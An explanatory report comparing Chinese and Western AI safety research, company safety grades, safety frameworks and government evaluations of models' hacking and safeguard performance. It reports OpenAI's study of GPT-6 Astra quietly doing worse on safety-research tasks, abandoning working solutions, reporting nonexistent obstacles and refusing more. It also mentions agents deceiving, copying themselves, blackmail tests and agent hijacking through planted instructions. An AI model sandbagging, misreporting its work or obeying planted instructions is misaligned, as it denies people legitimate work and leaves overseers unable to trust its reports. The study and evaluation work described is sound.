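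The study is limited because Anthropic wrote the situations and the training material, and relied heavily on its own models to generate and judge them. But other labs can try the method cheaply, because it uses only three million tokens, about a ten-millionth of what DeepSeek used to train V4.

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, some OpenAI researchers complained in August that the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher had made no progress for days on a study of sabotage by AI models, but advanced quickly after switching to another model.

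To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of each task the model finished. It also searched the model's written reasoning in records of everyday use by OpenAI staff.

| GPT-6 Astra | Safety research | Capabilities research |
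|---|---|---|
| Checklist items completed, paired tasks | 10% | 16% |
| Decided in its reasoning to help less without saying so, staff use | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Expressed ethical doubts in its reasoning, staff use | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Openly refused, staff use | 1.63% | 0.56% |

The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap on the paired tasks. Astra's gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI dropped every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the doubts contributed to the gap, because dropping those runs also removes the tasks that looked most objectionable.

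The 0.25 per cent figure is probably too low. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in most of the sessions that staff complained about, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors flagged nothing. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

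OpenAI also tracked the gap during training, and it grew from close to zero early in reinforcement learning to 6 points. On certain tests, one automated grader had scored quiet underperformance higher than open refusal or full effort, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap. If it did, the problem is related to DeepSeek's, since in both cases a model would have learned from a score that rewarded the wrong thing.

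### Who follows whom

Many Chinese papers address the same questions as Western ones. Labenz matched *Evaluation Faking*, a 2025 paper on models that behave differently when they notice a test, with Anthropic's work on the subject. *DeceptionBench* was matched with research by the British group Apollo Research. Another paper, with Zhou Bowen as senior author, is about how AI might build up its own resistance to new dangers and cites a Western research agenda in its first paragraph. Chinese work on interpretability was scarce in 2024 but now includes a March 2026 paper that looks inside models for the origins of moral indifference.

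Readers can't tell from similar papers alone who had an idea first. At a Chinese event in July, Labenz saw a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, which developers could then switch off or remove. Anthropic and the company AE Studio published a study of nearly the same idea that month, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Labenz believes the Chinese team came up with the idea independently. Both teams may also have built on a public paper from 2024. The method could be more useful to Chinese labs than to Anthropic, because a company that publishes its models' weights could remove the dangerous parts before release.

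Chinese researchers are most likely to be ahead on safety problems that they have a local reason to study. Two papers that Labenz mentions cover attacks on models that control robots, and defences against those attacks. Groups in Tianjin and Shanghai have tested whether a model's values carry over from one language to another and whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. The newsletter AI Safety in China has also featured Chinese work on safer protein models. These areas are promising, but a few paper titles aren't enough to show that Chinese researchers lead in them.

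The two sides differ most clearly on what training should aim for. Chinese safety researchers generally want models to follow clear rules and accept correction, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic also tries to give Claude a character and reasons for acting well. Labenz repeatedly asked in China whether anyone was working on a Confucian equivalent of Claude's constitution and found nobody. One professor told him that they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

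Chinese researchers seem to read Western work much more than the reverse. In July, Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub. Its speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as their models, and the research on display credited Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute and several American groups. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the opening. He also learned that a large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to produce daily reports on American discussions of AI safety. IT Home published its account of OpenAI's study within a day.

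Western researchers know about some Chinese work. Concordia says it briefed Google DeepMind, among others, on the 2023 edition of its report. Anyone can also experiment on Chinese models with open weights. The Reuters article *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* found at least 20 studies and evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Not all of those agents had Chinese developers. But researchers can use a Chinese model without reading Chinese safety papers, so counting how often each side cites the other would be a better test of who reads whom.

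Some safety research has to be done inside the companies, even when a model's weights are open. A professor at Tsinghua could try Anthropic's advice examples on a released GLM model, but repeating OpenAI's work on when the gap appeared would require versions of the model saved during training and a record of how the graders scored them. Zhipu and DeepSeek can keep this material for their own models, so the Chinese research that Western labs could learn most from would have to come from the companies.

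## How outside graders rate company safety practice

None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored above a C+. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, public test results and a company survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

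Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, each of which is the average of the experts' grades in that domain, with an A counted as 4 and an F as 0.

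| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
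| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Small differences in the totals are not meaningful. If one expert raised one grade by a single step, such as from D to D+, the company's total would rise by about 0.01, which is Zhipu's lead over Alibaba. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

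### Three leaders and everyone else

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, about the same as the Chinese companies. Meta scored above all three Chinese companies, Mistral scored below all three, and xAI scored between Alibaba and DeepSeek.

So the Index shows a gap between three labs and the rest of the industry, but gives little support to a general claim that Western companies are more careful than Chinese ones. It also covers only three Chinese companies, a small sample that leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model when the institute chose the companies in April, but the institute kept it in because of its continuing investment in research. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese average would be 0.88.

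The Chinese companies and the weaker Western ones have similar averages but lost marks in different domains. The Chinese companies did better on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba got a C−, Meta a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F. This domain covers things outsiders can largely observe, such as scores on public safety tests and reported incidents. On risk assessment, all three Chinese companies failed, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. That domain covers whether a company looked for dangerous abilities in its newest model, whether it let outsiders look too, and what it reported.

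The Chinese companies' current-harms grades may be somewhat too high. Reviewers marked down xAI because its chatbot Grok had reportedly produced sexual images of minors on a large scale, and Meta because of harm to children that led to a $375 million jury finding. American courts and newspapers make such cases public, and an English-speaking panel is less likely to hear of similar harm in China.

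The same domain includes military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on it between 2024 and 2026. US officials accuse Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese military, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny.

Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. The best Western grade in this domain was a D+, so a Chinese lab that copied the best Western practice would still score poorly.

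### What Zhipu does and what it lacks

Zhipu's grade fell from a D to a D− after the winter 2025 edition, although the reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Zhipu said in its survey answers that it had published no safety framework and had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its most capable model. Its work with outside partners on GLM-5.3 came in August, too late for the Index. The technical report for GLM-5, the model the Index examined, includes a score for finding software vulnerabilities, but only as a measure of skill.

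Zhipu's safety team, the Safety Center, has "10+" technical staff. If the number is close to ten, they make up about 1 per cent of the company's 981 employees. The survey asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Zhipu listed only product safety work, such as stopping users from getting around the model's refusals. The mechanistic interpretability research that Tang promised in July would therefore need new people or a new team.

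When asked how it would keep AGI controllable, Zhipu said it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. OpenAI and Meta, which face the same uncertainty, pointed to public documents.

Zhipu's best answers concerned emergencies. It said it could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly restrict particular abilities such as web browsing. It said it had tested both within the past year and had held a full live drill. It also reported a written plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and 24-hour contacts in government. Nobody has verified these answers, since the institute assumes that companies answer truthfully. Zhipu also can't roll back or restrict copies of its models that other people have downloaded.

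Open weights also change which tests matter, because anyone who has the files can train the model further to make it better at something dangerous. A careful developer would try this before release. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before releasing gpt-oss's weights, but not for GPT-5.5, whose weights it did not release. Zhipu appears to have tried it only for deception and autonomous behaviour.

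Zhipu also appears to have a written policy of telling a regulator when tests reveal an unacceptable risk. OpenAI told the institute that it has no such policy. But Zhipu hasn't published a framework, so outsiders can't know what it would consider unacceptable.

The reviewers attributed Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute criticized Alibaba and DeepSeek in the same words and gave all three companies identical recommendations.

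In October 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only chief executive in the Index to sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Nine months later, Tang announced the Touch High plan, whose goal is close to superintelligence. Zhipu could reconcile the two by stating which results would make it stop, as companies normally do in a safety framework.

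### Whether the grades measure safety or disclosure

A company that reports to its regulator in private will do badly on an index that relies on public documents. Chinese developers must register many of their public models and pass a security assessment before release, but these checks earn them few marks for openness. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) mention in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, but if the report is true, it was more careful than that grade suggests.

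Some of the indicators also favour companies that deal with Western institutions. Of the ten on information sharing, one covers a voluntary reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies, and another covers a European Union code of practice. Two more give credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the superintelligence statement that it organised. Zhipu did well on both but still got a D.

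The Future of Life Institute anticipated much of this criticism. It gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain and acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their regulators expect different things of them. The criticism is also weaker for the most serious dangers. When the institute collected its evidence, no binding national rule in China explicitly covered frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and reviewers would have learned very little about those risks from private filings about illegal content. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that Chinese rules mainly address content and security.

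This answer works well for risk assessment but less well for governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Zhipu still got an F in this domain, while Alibaba got a D− despite a documented case of retaliation, and Meta got a D+ while enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Zhipu's F probably reflects the reviewers' lack of information rather than evidence of bad governance.

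Developers outside China also often publish little about safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used AI agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of all entries. They found safety tests of the agent itself for only four agents. Nearly all of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so careful documentation of the underlying model often doesn't extend to the product people use.

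A grade based on disclosure is still useful to negotiators. An American official deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise needs to know what outsiders can check, and secret tests don't help with that. But an F doesn't prove that the company ran no tests.

### Promises made in Seoul and in China

In May 2024, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The framework was to set out the levels of risk Zhipu would not accept and what it would do if a model reached them. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies too, but only Zhipu signed at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

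Two years later, when the institute collected its evidence, neither Zhipu nor Mistral, another signatory, had published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek got similar grades, but they have not signed the Seoul commitments and so had not promised to publish one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed a domestic counterpart called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess models for safety before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The wording is so close to the Seoul text that Singer thinks the Seoul text was probably the model. The Chinese version says more about securing data and infrastructure, and it covers open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not single out. Unlike the Seoul text, it doesn't focus on setting red lines and deciding in advance what to do when a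 model crosses them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show businesses that it welcomed AI.

An updated version followed in July 2025, and five more companies signed it. Signatories promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", put a named leader in charge of safety and define realistic baselines for risk. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed these promises as generic.

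China's 2024 commitments may matter more than their vague wording suggests, because an industry alliance guided by the country's industry ministry organised them. The same alliance drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. A voluntary pledge in China can therefore be a first step towards binding rules, though nothing guarantees it.

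Chinese companies that want a detailed framework can adopt the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe it as working much like the Western ones. Before training a model, the developer estimates its likely abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. The developer tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release.

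The framework sets red lines for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. One is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which leaves unclear how much lowering is too much. The Index's reviewers make the same criticism of Western frameworks, which rarely set numerical thresholds. The larger problem is that the framework is not binding. As of June 2026, none of the three Chinese companies in the Index had published any framework.

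Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators make safety frameworks and their tests compulsory through China's existing system for handling disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and safety frameworks fit the first two phases. For prevention, developers would announce their tests, their thresholds and the safeguards for each threshold. They would then run the tests at set intervals as monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

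The proposal particularly suits open-weight developers, because prevention is the only phase in which they still control every copy of the model. It would also give Chinese companies a domestic reason to write frameworks, instead of requiring them to adopt a foreign custom. But the companies might send their frameworks only to the regulator, in which case foreign governments and outside graders would learn nothing from them, though Chinese officials would learn much more.

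Public checking has some support in China. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which came out in November. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that countries coordinate so that others can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent contributed, although the report does not represent their employers' views.

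### How Western labs weakened their frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. Meta's release of Muse Spark shows how they work. In tests, the model reached the "high" threshold Meta had set for chemical and biological risk, meaning that releasing it without safeguards could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta added safeguards, concluded from its own assessment that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model.

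The frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The one Anthropic wrote to comply with legislation defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would pass the first two thresholds but fall well short of OpenAI's. American companies would have to settle this difference to reach an agreement even among themselves, before including Chinese companies.

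All four of the highest-scoring companies have retreated from promises in earlier frameworks to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced its binding commitments in February 2026 with recommendations for the whole industry, and would now only consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pledge and that Meta had weakened its own.

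A serious argument for such conditions is that if the most careful lab stops alone, less careful ones will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful lab will have less influence over what happens next. But every lab can say this about its rivals, and if each will stop only when the others do, a pledge to pause no longer restrains anyone. The reviewers expected labs to respond to one another by lowering their safety standards.

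Anthropic's new policy did add some checks. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year an outsider reviews whether it followed its own procedures. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors pose a greater danger, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. Otherwise, the chief executive makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and a board committee can overrule the leaders.

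Outsiders still have little power over the leading labs. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind pays the outside experts who test its models, though it says the payment never depends on their conclusions. It also has the final say over what it publishes about the results. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff were already using its model widely before outsiders had finished testing it.

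In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Both would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. A Western pause now depends on Chinese participation, but the Chinese companies in the Index have not published thresholds at which they would stop. A published framework from Zhipu would therefore be more useful to negotiators than its effect on the company's grade suggests.

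## What tests of the models find

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing about safety. In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

For each danger, Concordia gives a model one score for capability and another for safety. Capability tests measure, for example, whether the model can exploit a flaw in a program, while safety tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests and answers honestly. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for a very capable model with poor safeguards. A weak model with few safeguards can have about the same index as a strong model with good ones, so the index alone doesn't show what a developer needs to fix.

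According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index recorded for any model rose within a year by 17 per cent for chemical risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track a record, which can only rise, so one careless developer could raise it while most of the others improved. Much of the rise probably came from models becoming more capable. The top score on one test of exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7, and reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

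The results don't divide neatly by country. Claude and GPT models stayed at low risk throughout. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the risk of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical misuse spiked and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. Almost all the models had poor biological safeguards. Only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of one set of harmful biology questions, even though four models already beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

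Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety was not. One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can write thousands of harmful requests and check whether the model declines them, but often can't tell when a model is lying about its own work. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. In the 2025 tests, only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Honesty is an indirect measure, because a model that behaves well in ordinary chats may behave badly once it has tools and can act, as Anthropic's blackmail tests showed.

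In July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The models had certainly become more capable. UK AISI says the April models GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. But version 2.0 may also include new tests or scoring, so the models may not have become several times as dangerous.

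Concordia describes itself as independent, but it also works with Zhipu. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Zhipu. The first monitoring report came out about a year before this joint work, so the collaboration is a poor reason to doubt the early results, though it is a better reason to want someone else to repeat Concordia's future tests of Zhipu's models.

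### Shanghai AI Laboratory's study

In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It examined seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line in the framework it wrote with Concordia. The newsletter Import AI reported that none of the models could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, and that the laboratory's concerns and results closely matched those of Western researchers.

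In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the study in February with 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, including GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 and ByteDance's Doubao, and five were Western, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six of the Chinese models and one of the Western models were open-weight, so any average difference between the Chinese and Western models could also be a difference between open and closed ones.

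The researchers tested hacking with prepared puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and find hidden text, and with PACEbench, a set of 32 more realistic environments in which the model has to find and exploit security flaws by itself. On the puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from their own errors. Tang's plan to train Zhipu's models for long projects targets this weakness, so commercial progress should also make them better at hacking.

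Liu and colleagues also found that making just 1 to 5 per cent of the training data bad examples was enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. This matters especially for open-weight models, because customers who retrain them on their own data could cause the problem by accident.

The team also tested remedies. After one training method, other models shifted a model's opinions by up to 62 per cent less. Safety reminders helped much less with agents that had picked up bad habits from their own memory and tools.

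### CAICT's tests of Chinese coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models for their use in cyberattacks. In July 2025 it tested 15 open models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its best rating.

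AI Safety in China reports that non-experts who asked the models for attack code got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time.

These tests help in judging the American evaluations, although they don't compare China with the West. A body under a Chinese ministry has little reason to make Chinese models look dangerous, yet it found much the same weakness in their safeguards as the US government did.

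CAICT's results are less useful to customers because it published most of them without the models' names. It invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026 and offered certificates to those that took part. A company that expects a bad rating can presumably choose not to take part.

### The American and British evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents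 running on the American models.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did considerably better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. Against attacks adapted to each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but when a request stated no bad purpose, it went along with developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) on all ten technical tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The biology test measured how willingly and fully the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

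To compare ability across many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that educators developed for marking exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

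A single ability score hides how much the gap varies by subject, as the results from July show.

| Test, score in per cent | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
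| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The models are nearly level on mathematics and science, partly because the tests have become too easy to separate them. GLM-5.2 scored between a third and four-fifths as high as the American models on software and hacking. A developer can make its model look nearly level with the leaders by choosing which tests to report, without falsifying any results. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and two of the tests were not public. V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on one of those two, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent.

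UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attack requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private testing firm Irregular similarly found that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks.

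A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

In July 2026 the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent. It never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

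K3 nevertheless completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 would do worse against an alert security team. Still, as recently as February, the models in the Shanghai study were failing hacking puzzles that required long planning.

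In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that governments should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far they trail American ones. K3 is a good example. If it breaks into a small company's unprotected network, the company is no better off just because an American model would have done so more reliably. Remler, who works at a Washington think tank, treats Chinese AI mainly as a threat to US security, but the argument applies equally to American models.

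### Why the testers disagree

Concordia found in 2025 that open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones, except on biology. Around the same time, CAISI, a US government body, found DeepSeek's open models far less secure than the American models it tested. These results are compatible because CAISI compared DeepSeek only with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two families that did best in Concordia's tests, while Concordia tested a broader group of closed models. CAISI's results therefore show that DeepSeek was behind those two families, but are little evidence of how it compares with Grok.

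Testers also disagree because they use different tasks. CAISI's eight-month gap for V4 Pro is an average over five equally weighted subjects, while UK AISI's five-month gap is for short hacking tasks. On the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking when it came out.

Findings also go out of date while people continue to quote them. In June 2026, Remler cited the 12-fold hijacking figure as a fact about agents running on DeepSeek models, although it came from a version of R1 that was about a year old. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but seven months later V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

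The same test can give different results for the same model. In their July reports, the American and British institutes give GLM-5.2 scores of 21.4 and 24 per cent respectively on ExploitBench. CAISI also found that the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. A lead of two or three points is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

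The developers' extra filters make a larger difference. CAISI has them switched off when it measures the ability of American models, since refusals would lower the scores. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't get Mythos Preview to reach its 57 per cent on ExploitBench, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use the full ability behind its 21 per cent. The ability scores don't show how filtered American models compare with unfiltered Chinese ones on the same hacking tasks, which is the comparison needed to estimate the danger from criminals.

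Chinese and American officials also disagree about what counts as unsafe. CAICT observes that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese technical standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk.

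The American government has tested for the opposite fault. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek counted agreement with inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming, and found four times as much of it as in American models. A later CAISI evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A model can therefore lose marks in an American test for giving the official answer about a political event that would gain it marks in a Chinese one.

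The Shanghai laboratory's tests for hacking, biological weapons and deception closely resemble Western ones. Negotiators could start with these areas and leave out political content, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 already does.

### What remains untested

The British and American evaluations of Chinese models cover general ability, hacking, safeguards, hijacking and censorship. They include almost nothing about loss of control, such as whether a model deceives its developers or tries to copy itself. The broadest comparisons of Chinese and Western models on those dangers come from Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory, both Chinese. If Western institutes ran the same tests, they could check those findings and would give both governments results they had reason to trust.

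Official testers have also done little testing of altered models. CAISI tested only the safeguards that came with GLM-5.2 and notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For an open-weight model, a high refusal rate mainly shows that it won't help people who lack the skill to train the refusals away.

Tests also often come late. Remler found that by June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after their release. Remler wants assessments within 72 hours of release, but even that would be too late to stop the release of an open-weight model. Testers would need the developer to cooperate by giving them access beforehand.

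Outsiders know least about models that companies use only internally. The Shanghai researchers could choose only from models available by 31 January, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro from downloaded weights. That method won't work for closed models such as Doubao, or for GLM-5.4 until Zhipu releases its weights.

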